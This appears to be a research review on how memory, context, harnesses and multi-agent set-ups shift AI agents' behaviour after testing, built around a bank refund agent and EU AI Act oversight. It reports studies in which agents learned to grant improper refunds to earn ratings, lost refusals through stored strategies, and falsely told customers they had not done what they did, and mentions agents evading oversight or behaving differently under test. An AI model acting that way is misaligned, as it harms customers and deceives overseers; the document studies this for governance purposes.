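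| Activity | Stated answers that changed | Actions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 24.4% to 54.7% | 17.8% to 40.6% |
| Persuasion | 24.4% to 72.7% | 19.4% to 43.3% |
| Reading | 6.7% to 27.2% | 9.1% to 25.6% |
| Research | 1.7% to 10.8% | 8.1% to 24.7% |

*Each range runs from the least to the most changeable model.*

Research is the closest of these to an agent's ordinary work, and stated answers were fairly stable after it. GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its answers after research but 54.7% after a debate. Some of the changes in every row may be random variation.

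An auditor of one run would struggle to use these results, because the cause of a changed answer is hard to locate. Geng and colleagues blanked out between 10 and 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question and repeated the reading test. After reading conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed between 83% and 90% of its answers on the topics chosen for this test. The shift apparently came from the text as a whole, so there may be no single passage that caused it. All the models date from 2025, and the size of the shift may well be different in current ones.

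More context can also make an agent safer. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave seven open-weight models 400 harmful requests, either at the start of a session or after up to twenty ordinary tasks. Every model behaved more safely later in the session. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, acted safely 5.7% of the time at the start and 57.8% after twenty tasks. The safest model, a version of Gemma 4, went from 82.9% to 91.8%.

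One gain is nearly six times the other in percentage points, but both models' rates of unsafe responses fell by a little over half after twenty tasks. Across all seven models, the relative reduction ranged from 30% to 55%. The improvement remained when the researchers replaced the agent's own replies with random text, so it came mainly from the ordinary requests in the context.

These results are compatible with the findings on memory because the studies tested different kinds of requests. Sun and colleagues tested openly harmful requests, while Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested innocent ones that brought up the wrong stored material. A bank that tests each case in a fresh session may therefore underestimate how well its agent refuses fraudsters and overestimate how well it handles honest customers. The models here are small or medium-sized, and the strongest had the least room to improve.

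### Agents that revise their own memory, tools or workflow

Some agents save lessons from past tasks, write their own tools or reorganise the steps they follow. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether these changes make agents less safe. One of their experiments is the closest parallel to the refund. A customer-service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of simulated customers and stored each outcome with the customer's rating. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test queries. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The researchers found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

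An auditor could find that event in the logs, but an average over the 100 rounds would obscure it. The event comes from only one sequence of runs. In a larger test, the researchers wrote 40 cases with a history of similar rewards and gave them to seven models. The models acted against the interests of the customer or the company in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the stored history. An instruction to treat memories as reference material reduced the rate to 51.4%. The researchers designed the cases to tempt the models, so the results show that memory can cause such behaviour, but not how often it does.

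Other kinds of revision had large effects too. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B refused 99.4% of harmful requests without stored strategies and 54.4% with strategies distilled from ordinary programming tasks. Its rate of successfully producing harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, so at least 97% of the later failures depended on the stored strategies. Another system rearranged its own workflow to improve its programming scores, and its refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow looked harmless because it only generated three answers and chose among them, but the most detailed answer was sometimes the most harmful. When eight models wrote tools and later reused them in sensitive situations, 65.5% of cases were unsafe on average, but that test had no before-and-after comparison.

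All the models in these experiments are from 2025 or earlier. Among the 2026 follow-ups, *SEABench* has the most useful comparison, because it includes an unrevised copy of each agent. Its three base models include Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5. In 3,435 attempts each, the self-revising agents had 1,105 safety failures (32.2%) and the unrevised copies had 833 (24.3%). At least 272 of the self-revising agents' failures, or about a quarter, therefore depended on the revisions. On 720 tests from sequences in which the benchmark's search had already found trouble, the self-revising agents failed 43.9% of the time and the unrevised copies never failed. Because those tests were selected this way, the first comparison is better evidence of what a typical self-revising agent does under this kind of stress test.

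*MemEvoBench* (2026) likewise found that attacks succeeded much less often when the researchers removed the accumulated memory. In a case study in *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), an agent built on MiniMax-M2.7 saved a procedure during a malicious task and used it in a new session, when a user asked for help with routine software packaging. The same model did not repeat the unsafe action when it couldn't save procedures. The log contains the call to the saved procedure, so a trace like this is direct evidence about one run.

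### The harness

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) measures how an agent's set-up affects its performance. A coding agent had to find and operate a specialist scientific model, such as one that uses images to estimate how far away galaxies are. The researchers varied how much the agent was told about the task, whether it reasoned between steps, how firmly the prompt asked it to check its answer, how much time it had, and which of three sizes of Qwen3.5 it ran on. They tested all 432 combinations five times on each of four tasks, for 2,160 runs per task.

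In 42% of the combinations, the agent finished the task in some of its five runs but not in others. Even among serious attempts, slightly more than half of the variation in scores came from differences between runs of the same combination. An auditor therefore learns little from rerunning a disputed task once and getting a different result. Wiedmann and colleagues estimate that comparing two set-ups reliably takes about five runs.

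Information about the task had the largest effect on every task with a usable score. It moved the average score by 1.5 to 1.9 times the typical spread between repeated runs, compared with 0.2 to 1.3 times for model size. The ranking only partly held when the researchers repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, for which time mattered more than information. They measured performance but not compliance with rules, and did not vary memory or the number of agents.

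Huyut tested compliance directly by running four models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash Next, on 156 cases in each of five harnesses, for a total of 3,120 episodes. In the simplest harness, the bank's software looked everything up and the model made one decision. The second let the model call tools step by step. The other three modified the second: one made the model search for the bank's policy, one added a long customer history, and one had a second copy of the model review each action and message.

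Averaged over the models, the share of cases handled correctly varied only from 87.3% to 92.1% across harnesses. Qwen handled 93.6% correctly with the reviewer and 82.1% when it had to search for the policy. It made 10 errors with the reviewer and 28 with search, so at least 64% of its errors in the search harness depended on the choice of harness. The harness made no detectable difference for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but the test of whether the effect differs between models fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.07).

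One group of cases resembled the dispute agent's work, because the model could refund fees only up to a limit and had to pass on anything larger. It handled 87% to 96% of these correctly, depending on the harness. Results varied less between harnesses in cases about customers' right to withdraw from a loan within 14 days. The models got only 67% to 71% of these right, mostly because they miscounted days. An ordinary validation test could have caught that fault before launch.

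Huyut also found that in 26% of the 287 episodes with a violation, the agent told the customer that it had not done what it had just done. An auditor who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. Huyut tested recent models of a kind that a bank could run on its own servers, but with their reasoning switched off. Stronger models may do better.

Several larger comparisons found that the harness matters little on average. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models from February 2026 on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three harnesses, with 60,112 scored answers. Two of the harnesses, one that alternates reasoning with actions and one with several agents, each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, which was within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating results as equivalent. The third harness,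 which splits a question into parts for separate calls to the model and then merges the answers, lowered the score by 7.3 points. Overall, the choice of harness explained 0.5% of the variation in results, and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%.

The averages hide large changes in opposite directions. On questions that test whether a model tells users what they want to hear, the splitting harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The models also only answered questions and made no payments, so the results give limited reassurance to an auditor of an agent's actions.

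Results for coding agents are similar. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in realistic software projects and, according to Huyut, found almost the same rate of harmful violations in three agent frameworks. The rate was high, at more than 54% even for the best model. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) attributes 81% of the variance in coding ability to the model, 14% to the harness and 5% to the particular pairing. These estimates are rough because they come from only ten models and ten harnesses, and the harness's share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Some of the models were as old as GPT-4o, and models that differ this much in ability naturally account for most of the variance. A bank that has already chosen its model needs to know only how much the harness changes that model's behavior.

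In both Huyut's and Gringras's experiments, the harness that did the most harm left information out of the model's context. Huyut's search harness included the policy only if the model searched for it, and violations rose from 10.3% to 17.1% when the search missed the relevant section. Gringras's splitting harness omitted the multiple-choice options from most of the separate calls. These results, along with the effect of information in Wiedmann's experiment, suggest that a harness affects an agent's behavior largely through what it puts into the context.

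### Teams of agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one acting as project manager and eight as programmers. The study used five Claude models and ran each set-up about 30 times. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. These goals conflict because treating 27 of the 28 sepsis patients in the test set of 100 already raises the average to $1,445. The experiment therefore measures which goal the agents sacrifice.

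Teams of agents sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An auditor could not have predicted either pattern from a single agent's safety result.

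The runtime material that differs here is what the manager assigns. Each programmer receives one part of the job and tends to stay within it, so nobody takes charge of the whole. Teams tested the finished sepsis program less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix what they noticed. Differences in these three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap, although the link was weaker for the recommender. Reviews by other agents did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to appoint one agent as safety lead and have the manager write a safety specification.

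An auditor can check these behaviours in a single run, because the transcripts show whether any agent tested the finished program. The average gap is less useful for an audit, because it was impossible to meet all the goals at once and most real tasks are less extreme. The experiment used only Claude models, and newer ones have come out since.

### Drift over long use

The most specific numbers on drift come from a simulation. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes an Agent Stability Index that combines twelve measures in four groups:

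ASI = 0.30 × consistency of responses + 0.25 × tool use + 0.25 × coordination between agents + 0.20 × behavioural boundaries

Each group has a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. Rath calculates the index over windows of 50 interactions and flags drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. Rath simulated 847 workflows using assumed characteristics of GPT-4 and two Claude 3 models. Agents that drifted completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones, but this decline follows from the assumptions. Al-Tawaha and colleagues nevertheless cite the work as a measurement of how behaviour degrades.

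The index could still be useful on real logs, but only for detecting trends, because a single $450 payment would hardly change an average over 50 interactions.

Most of the measured evidence that agents change over long use comes from agents that store something, such as the agents with growing memories in Al-Tawaha's experiments and the refund agent in Shao's. This is to be expected, because an agent with a frozen model, an unchanged harness and an empty memory starts every run from the same point.

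### Comparing the effects

The table lists the main results. The last column uses the formula from the start of this section, or paired cases where a study has them. It is blank where a study measured something other than a failure rate.

| What changed | Study | Size of effect | Failures that depended on the change, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: the agent did not open the record behind an outdated note | Nakayashiki | 16 to 96 points, depending on the model | 96% |
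| Memory: long, harmless customer history | Huyut | 1.5 points | 16% |
| Memory: strategies saved by a coding agent | Shao and colleagues | 20 points | 97% |
| Memory and other self-revisions | *SEABench* | 8 points | 25% |
| Context: no ordinary tasks before a harmful request | Sun and colleagues | 9 to 52 points | 30% to 55% |
| Context: research or debate | Geng and colleagues | 2% to 55% of stated answers changed | |
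| Harness: best against worst of five | Huyut | 2 to 11.5 points | up to 64% |
| Harness: splitting questions into parts | Gringras | 7 points on average; up to 19 for one model | |
| Team instead of a single agent | Srinivasan and colleagues | 1 to 59 points | |

The studies measured different things, and the largest effects come from scenarios that researchers built to produce them, so these results don't show that memory matters more than the harness. The spread within a row is also often larger than the difference between rows. Memory alone ranges from 1.5 points for a large amount of irrelevant history to 96 for a note that governs the decision being made, as the false note in the refund case clearly does.

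Stronger models don't reliably show smaller effects either. Mythos Preview had the largest team gap on one task and the smallest on another. The bank therefore can't infer its note's effect from any of these studies. It would have to repeat the payment decision many times with the note and many times without it, using its own model and harness.

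## Can a document written before a run describe it?

A bank that repeats the disputed payment with and without the false note will learn something its pre-launch tests did not reveal. Sceptics about model cards and validation files go further and argue that no document written before launch could have revealed it, however carefully the reviewers worked. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

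1. A model card or validation file reports tests of a fixed version under conditions the testers chose.
2. What an agent does in a run also depends on material that arrived after those tests.
3. That material can decide the outcome an auditor has to explain.
4. Nobody can list the possible material in advance or sample it adequately.
5. An auditor therefore can't use the document to explain or certify a particular run.

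Narayanan and Nagaraj nearly state the whole argument when they write that a validation pass certifies only the lines of reasoning the agent happened to follow during it. The first three premises are hard to deny. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth, and the conclusion is too strong as it stands.

### Premise 1: the document reports tests of a fixed version

A banker could object that a validation file keeps growing after launch, because monitoring adds evidence, and that reviewers can approve some foreseen changes ahead of time. Narayanan and Nagaraj would speed up this process with a live inventory. Software would update an agent's status whenever the agent failed a test, drifted, or received a new underlying model, and an agent without a current "validated" status could not run. The riskiest agents would first need a baseline of at least 500 samples of their reasoning. The only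 evidence for the design so far is a simulation of 17 agents.

More frequent updates shorten the gap between the document and the run but don't close it. Even if the bank renewed the dispute agent's status one second before a run, the next tool result would arrive after the renewal. The proposed inventory records an agent's model, tools, prompt and links to other systems, but not the contents of its memory. The false note would have changed the dispute agent's status only if the drift monitor had detected a change in the agent's reasoning.

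### Premise 2: the run depends on later material

Every program depends on inputs that arrive after testing. A spreadsheet's totals depend on figures typed in years after the vendor tested it, and nobody concludes that the testing was pointless. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) accept much of this objection in *Beyond Component Testing*, a survey of 262 papers. Software testers have long dealt with programs that behave differently from one run to the next, and engineers already test control systems for stale data and bad timing.

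Mirto and colleagues argue that agents introduce or greatly worsen three problems. Testers can't write down every acceptable sequence of actions, so they have no complete standard for marking a run right or wrong. Agents and tools communicate partly in ordinary language, whose meaning can shift without anyone changing a formal specification. And memory lets earlier runs alter later ones.

A spreadsheet has none of these problems. Any two numbers have one correct sum, and text typed into a neighbouring cell doesn't change how addition works. In the refund case, a stored sentence effectively changed the bank's limit. *Policy Cards* (2025), a proposal for machine-readable rules for agents, similarly argues that one can vouch for an agent only together with the rules it operates under, because the same model can behave differently under different constraints.

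### Premise 3: later material can decide the outcome

The measured effect of runtime material on a model's behavior ranges from negligible to nearly total, and it may well be small in ordinary work. A defender of validation could argue that a well-tested model will usually behave as it did in the tests, whatever it reads.

That may be true of most runs, but auditors don't pick runs at random. They come in after a complaint or a loss, so a cause that is rare overall but usually leads to failure will be common among the cases they see. The premise is also only that later material *can* decide an outcome, and one case, such as the refund, is enough to show that.

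### Premise 4: nobody can list or sample the material in advance

If the dispute agent's memory could hold any combination of forty notes, there would be about 1.1 trillion possible memories before the agent had read a single letter. Testers wouldn't try them all. They divide inputs into classes, such as outdated notes or hostile letters, and test a few cases from each. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft whose first author is a former acting head of the OCC, lists outdated data and hidden instructions among the scenarios a bank should test.

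Testing by class can require few test cases. If outdated notes make the agent fail 40% of the time, six test cases with such notes have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure, since the chance that all six pass is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%.

Somebody has to think of the class first, and the cases within it have to behave alike. An outdated prohibition makes an agent too cautious, while an outdated permission makes it too generous, so a tester whose six cases were all prohibitions could miss the fault behind the refund. Testers get limited help from research. Of the 262 papers surveyed by Mirto and colleagues, only 40 studied systems with persistent memory, and only 14 were mainly about whether evidence stays valid over time.

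Testers also need the classes in the right proportions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that sorts photographs of cats and dogs and gets 95% of cats and 85% of dogs right. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94% accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Both tested honestly, but Germany, where the customer will use the program, has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Either tester could have reached this figure by weighting the cat and dog results in that ratio.

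Wiesbrock's remedy is to model how often each condition occurs in real use and draw the tests from that model. The main example is detecting obstacles on railway tracks, where an engineer can look up how often it snows. Nobody has such records for notes that an agent has not written yet.

Strict permissions are a more promising answer to the premise, because they limit what any input can do. If the payment function refuses every sum above $200, no refund can exceed $200, whichever of the 1.1 trillion memories the agent has. The bank needs to test the cap, but it doesn't have to think of the note in advance. However, the cap limits only the amount. The agent could still pay $190 to someone who is owed nothing, or turn down a customer with a good claim. The bank could keep removing options until no such errors were possible, but the system would then have so little left to decide that it would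 hardly be an agent.

### The arithmetic for the dispute agent

There were no failures in the 2,000 past disputes, so the bank's 95% upper bound on the failure rate was about 0.15%, or about 150 failures a year.

Now suppose that 2% of live runs carry an outdated note, that the agent fails in 40% of those, and that it fails in 0.1% of the rest. (These rates are invented.)

| Live runs in a year | Number | Failure rate | Failures |
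|---|---|---|---|
| With an outdated note | 2,000 | 40% | 800 |
| Without one | 98,000 | 0.1% | 98 |
| All | 100,000 | 0.9% | 898 |

The true rate is six times the upper bound, even though the formula behind the bound is correct. The clean test result was also plausible, since an agent that fails 0.1% of the time without notes has about a 13.5% chance of getting through 2,000 such cases without a failure.

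The assumption that failed was that the test cases resembled live cases. If the reviewers had drawn 2,000 disputes from this live mix, they would have expected about 18 failures, with about a one in 70 million chance of seeing none.

The assumption may well have been true on launch day, when the agent had no notes, but it became false as the agent wrote notes and the bank's rules changed. Even a perfect sample at launch could therefore have given the reviewers a misleading figure.

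The bank also can't correct the figure by reweighting, as the testers with the cats and dogs could, because it has no results for runs with outdated notes. Based on the file, the failure rate in those runs could be anything up to 100%. Even if the bank knew that they made up 2% of live work, it could claim only that the overall failure rate is at most about 2.1% (2% × 100% + 98% × 0.15%).

Suppose the bank then tests the agent again on a proper sample and correctly reports a 0.9% failure rate. This helps the bank decide whether to keep the agent, but the auditor can learn almost nothing from it about the $450 refund. A run has a 40% chance of failing with a note and a 0.1% chance without one, so no individual run has a 0.9% chance, and the auditor can't tell from the average which kind of run this was.

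The auditor also already knows that the payment was wrong and is trying to find out why. Outdated notes are present in 800 of the 898 failures (89%), so it makes sense to check them first. Blaming a note would be a mistake in the other 98, and the auditor needs evidence from the run to tell which group a failure belongs to.

### The conclusion: no explanation or certificate for a particular run

One reply is that no document about any machine describes a particular use of it. A car's safety approval doesn't explain a particular crash, and people don't consider that a flaw in the approval.

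This is a fair point, but it accepts the conclusion and disputes only whether it is a criticism. Cars and agents still differ in degree. Car makers know in advance that speed, steering and braking matter in a crash, so they can fit a recorder for those few quantities, whereas any sentence in an agent's context might matter. A bank that treats the validation file as its main evidence about individual payments is relying on it for more than anyone expects from a car's approval.

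Hsu and colleagues object more convincingly that a document can certify limits on an agent's actions instead of their outcomes. Their proposed profile states how much an agent may do alone, in what setting it may act, which kinds of action it may take and which controls apply. For platforms where staff build many agents, they propose a ceiling that applies to every session, so a single session that exceeded it would prove the claim false.

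A failure rate, such as 0.9% of runs, does not rule out any outcome in a particular run, but a claim about every run can. If the claim "The agent cannot pay more than $200" is true, it rules out a larger payment in every run, including those with notes nobody foresaw, and an auditor can apply it directly to a disputed run. Conclusion 5 is therefore false as stated, because some documents written in advance do certify something about a particular run.

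To rely on such a claim, though, the auditor needs evidence that the control was working during that run. Hsu and colleagues describe a profile as evidence about a configuration at one point in time, and accept that some risk remains between checks. Under their scheme, the claim also lapses if the agent leaves its stated boundary, so somebody has to establish whether it did. The same applies to certifying a process. If a bank certified that staff approve every change to the agent's memory, the auditor would still have to check that someone had approved the change in question.

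If the bank had certified the $200 limit, the $450 payment would have proved the certificate wrong. The auditor would have learned that a control was missing or switched off, but not why the agent asked for $450. The sceptical argument supports a narrower conclusion than the one it draws. A document written before a run can rule out some outcomes, given evidence that the controls were on, but it can't explain why the agent chose one of the remaining outcomes.

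### What the documents are still good for

Model cards and validation files are still worth writing. Their most obvious use is to keep bad models out. Just 59 test cases without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a model fails less than 5% of the time on cases like those. A model that failed more often would make over 5,000 serious errors a year at this bank, and the bank can detect the problem before launch, without any customer losing money. Ordinary tests also catch many faults unrelated to runtime material, such as miscounting the days in a deadline. The check also works for updates. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, the vendor of a payments agent ships a new model version, and the bank suspends the agent's profile until it has retested the agent.

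The documents also let a bank compare models before choosing one. If two models were tested on the same 2,000 disputes, the mix of cases was the same for both, though their ranking could change if the mix of live cases is very different.

Documents written before a run also assign responsibility. Somebody approved an agent that could write its own notes, and somebody connected it to a payment function with no cap. A signed approval shows who accepted these arrangements, while a log of the run would show what the agent did with them. Hsu and colleagues' scheme requires a named owner to sign every profile.

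Finally, an auditor needs a baseline to interpret a log. A $450 refund looks like any other payment until the auditor finds a document that sets the limit at $200. The validation file also supplies a statistical baseline. At 100,000 disputes a year, the bank handles about 2,000 a week. If the bound of 0.15% applied to live work, the bank would expect at most about three failures a week, while the invented rates produce about 18. The bank could notice the problem within a week or two, but only if somebody was checking the payments. The medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes the same point about drug trials, where the meaning of a report of zero harmful events depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

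### Can banks extend model risk management to agents?

The OCC and the other agencies excluded agentic AI from their April 2026 guidance because the technology is new and changing quickly. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objected that this left bankers to sort out the problems themselves.

Some think the existing approach can work with changes. The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* argues that model risk management already covers the right basic questions: how a model works, how the bank tests and monitors it, and who is accountable. The association represents banks that have already paid for these procedures, so it has a reason to favor them. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, makes a similar case for examiners' current tools. The OCC (2026)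 has since taken a similar position in a framework that tells its examiners to supplement existing practices, including model risk management, and not to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, gives the most detailed account of which parts of model risk management carry over to agents. It concludes that the "governance scaffolding" "transfers almost intact". A bank can keep its inventory, its design review, and its separation between the people who build, check and audit a system. Effective challenge and monitoring carry over only partly, because attackers adapt to whatever the reviewers test and some systems behave differently when they detect a test.

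Other parts fail, mainly because an agent's output is an action. A credit model produces a number, and there is usually time for someone to question it before the bank lends. An agent may already have sent the money. The risk also builds up over a run. If each step has a chance *h* of a harmful action, Nagaraj and Lee put the chance of at least one in *T* steps at

1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

With *h* at 0.1% and twenty steps, this comes to about 2%, so a validator who tested only single decisions would badly underestimate the risk of a whole run. (The formula treats every step as equally risky, which a false note would upset.)

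Nagaraj and Lee also argue that banks can't cover this risk with capital, the money they hold against bad loans. Capital can make up for a lost refund, but it can't undo the leak of a customer's records. Nagaraj and Lee would prevent that kind of harm by making the action impossible, which gives them a reason to favour hard limits like the payment cap over better testing.

Narayanan and Nagaraj sound much more critical of the existing approach, and describe the static inventory as facing "structural obsolescence". They argue that adding a few fields for tools and dependencies would not be enough, because people would still review the entries periodically while the agent changed between reviews. Sriram Nagaraj appears to be an author of both papers, and the two positions are more compatible than their language suggests. The roles and duties of model risk management can carry over, but not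 the assumption that a system stays the same from one review to the next. If a bank extends its procedures without replacing that assumption, its files will be well organised but won't explain the refund.

### Evidence for each action

In *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, Sirkkavaara (2026) argues that oversight of agents needs evidence "per action, not per model". (Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns human oversight.) The post's example is an agent that may read, export and delete data. Each action passes any reasonable test on its own, but the sequence looks like theft. Sirkkavaara wants the system to permit each consequential action, refuse it or refer it to a person, and to record the reason. The post also recommends an open-source tool for this.

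Remy Wehrung, a commenter, replied that the more basic question is why anyone gave the agent those three permissions together. Wehrung added that regulators don't supervise banks by reviewing every employee's keystrokes. Sirkkavaara answered that banks do score every transaction automatically and send a small share to staff. Without records of what an agent did, Sirkkavaara argued, outsiders have only the company's word that the agent's permissions were sensible. Both eventually agreed that design documents and runtime evidence complement each other.

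Wehrung's question is worth asking about the refund because the bank's policy set a limit of $200, but its payment function accepted $450. A check on each action could have stopped the payment, but only if it took the limit from the bank's approved policy. A check that relied on the agent's notes would have found a limit of $500 and let the payment through.

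## When a changed agent stops being the system that was assessed

The bank's 2,000 test results are evidence about the agent that paid the $450 only if that agent still matched, in the respects that matter, the one the reviewers tested. Its weights were the same, but its memory had changed. If the bank ran two copies of the agent, an auditor who found a fault in one would have to decide whether to suspect the same fault in the other.

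An audit therefore needs a rule for deciding when two versions or copies count as the same system for its purposes. Philosophers call sameness over time *diachronic identity* and sameness between two things at one time *synchronic identity*. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) applies both ideas to AI regulation. In one example, a company supplies software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the company retrains the model overnight for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new type of explanation, while hospital engineers make changes of their own. Accuracy stays stable, so the company insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians think it is now a different system that needs a full reassessment.

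### The EU AI Act's test

The EU AI Act's rule on *substantial modification* covers changes over time to *high-risk* systems, such as those that rank job applicants. The provider (roughly, the company that puts the system on the market) must first complete a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. These duties will apply only from late 2027 or 2028 (Schnurr, 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*).

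The dispute agent probably isn't high-risk, since Nannini and colleagues classify customer-service agents as high-risk only if they contribute to decisions about matters such as credit or insurance. But a bank could still use the test. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) suggests the Act's approach as a voluntary scheme for any AI system.

Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

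1. It happens after the system has gone on the market or into use.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
3. It affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or it alters the purpose that the assessment covered.

The requirements include human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so a serious fall in accuracy can be enough even if the purpose stays the same. The definition does not require a person to have made the change, so an agent that rewrites its own instructions could meet all three conditions.

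A substantially modified system counts as new and needs a new assessment. Under *Article 43*, on the European Commission's website, this duty applies even if the current user keeps using the system. *Recital 128*, part of the explanatory preamble, sets a lower threshold than the definition of substantial modification because it covers any change that *may* affect compliance. Recitals aren't binding, so the definition should prevail, though a cautious provider might follow the recital.

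Schnurr points to general EU product guidance, under which companies need not repeat tests on aspects of a product that a change did not affect. That works well for a machine with a new motor, but it is harder to say which aspects of an agent a change did not affect, because every tool description and stored note can enter the same context.

Schnurr also gives examples that the definition doesn't clearly settle. In one, an employer lowers the cut-off score in its recruitment software, using settings that the vendor supplied. This changes the risk to applicants but not the code or training data. In another, the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version. Schnurr suggests that regulators classify changes by whether they affect the model, the system around it (such as tools or prompts), the safeguards, or the people responsible. None of these categories explicitly includes notes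 that a system writes for itself. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines in June 2026. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or contributed to the series that includes Schnurr's paper, and such companies would benefit from a high threshold.

### Changes determined in advance

The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after launch. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, assessed it and described it in the technical documentation. The recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which could well cover an agent that stores notes, even though its weights are frozen.

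It is less clear what "determined in advance" would mean for a note. A provider can state that the agent will write notes, but not what they will contain. Retraining raises a similar problem, since nobody knows the new weights beforehand either. According to Ferrario and Hatherley, the provider instead defines which updates it allows and how far it expects performance to shift. Schnurr adds that changes beyond the limits in the risk assessment could create new risks, so the exception should not cover them.

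Providers therefore have a reason to define the initial assessment broadly. A bank could declare that its agent "may store any useful information" and treat every later note as foreseen. Nannini and colleagues' reading would prevent this, because the provider must also have tested the behaviour and assessed its risks.

The US Food and Drug Administration has used a similar mechanism for medical devices, the *predetermined change control plan*. Ferrario and Hatherley describe an early form of it, based on publications from 2021. The maker listed the kinds of change it expected to make to the model and wrote a protocol setting out the methods and controls for making them while keeping the device safe and effective. Monitoring in real use accompanied the plan.

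Such a plan suits changes that the maker carries out, because the maker can test a retrained model before releasing it. But an agent writes a memory note in the middle of a run, with no release step, and the note can affect another dispute minutes later.

A plan could still cover notes if the harness applied the protocol automatically. The bank might allow notes about a merchant's replies or a customer's preferred contact method, and prohibit notes about limits, permissions or policy. Software outside the model would check each note before saving it and delete it after 30 days. The bank would also rerun its tests every month with the current memory. The plan would then prohibit the false note, and the software should reject it. The software might miss a note that raised the limit in indirect wording, and a permitted note could become outdated within 30 days. But an auditor could at least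 check whether the plan allowed the note and whether the software had examined it.

A plan for one system also doesn't protect the systems that depend on it. In Schnurr's hospital example, one program estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and another uses the estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. If the maker of the first program updates it within its plan and makes it more accurate, the alarms may still become less reliable because they were set for the old estimates. The same could happen to a dispute agent that relies on verdicts from a fraud-checking agent.

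### Drift and the boundary of runtime state

Nannini and colleagues sort an agent's changes by how well the original assessment covers them.

- *Anticipated adaptation* includes choosing tools from a documented list, learning from the context within a session, and retrieving documents. The assessment covers these if the provider foresaw, tested, documented and risk-assessed them.
- *Continued learning* changes the weights through use. It may be a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee and test it.
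- *Emergent drift* includes a memory that gradually changes how the agent works, unexpected combinations of tools, and strategies for avoiding oversight. Nannini and colleagues consider this the hardest case.

The dispute agent doesn't fit neatly into one category, because the bank anticipated that it would retrieve notes but not that a note would replace the refund limit.

Drift is hard to assess partly because it can look like chance. An agent that averages two improper refunds a month will make four or more in about one month in seven, even if it hasn't changed. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider can't tell drift from chance unless it defines the *runtime state*, meaning the tools, memory and rules in force at a given time, and can replay it. Without that definition, they write, substantial modification is "unmeasurable by design". They conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift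 nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

This claim is too strong as worded. A rise from two improper refunds a month to twenty is not chance, and a bank can see it in the payment data without knowing anything about the agent's memory. A bank can also recognise a change of purpose without statistics. But it can't easily tell a change in the agent from a change in the disputes. Al-Tawaha and colleagues had the same difficulty with their email agent.

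The proposed remedy addresses that problem well. Providers would save versioned snapshots of the tool list, memory and rules at set intervals, and monitor behaviour against the results of the original assessment. Software would detect when the agent drifted past a threshold, and providers would follow a written procedure to decide whether the change met the legal test. With snapshots, the bank can run the same disputes through the agent's January and April states. It would need to run roughly 1,200 disputes through each state to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.9%.

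Snapshots also help with a mismatch that Nannini and colleagues see between product law and agents. EU product guidance treats a software modification as an event, such as installing an update, but an agent's memory changes continuously, so it may be unclear when the old system ended. If the bank has daily snapshots for 90 days and the fault persisted once it appeared, the bank can find the day of the change by testing the middle snapshot, discarding the half without the change, and repeating. This would take seven tests and about 8,400 disputes in total.

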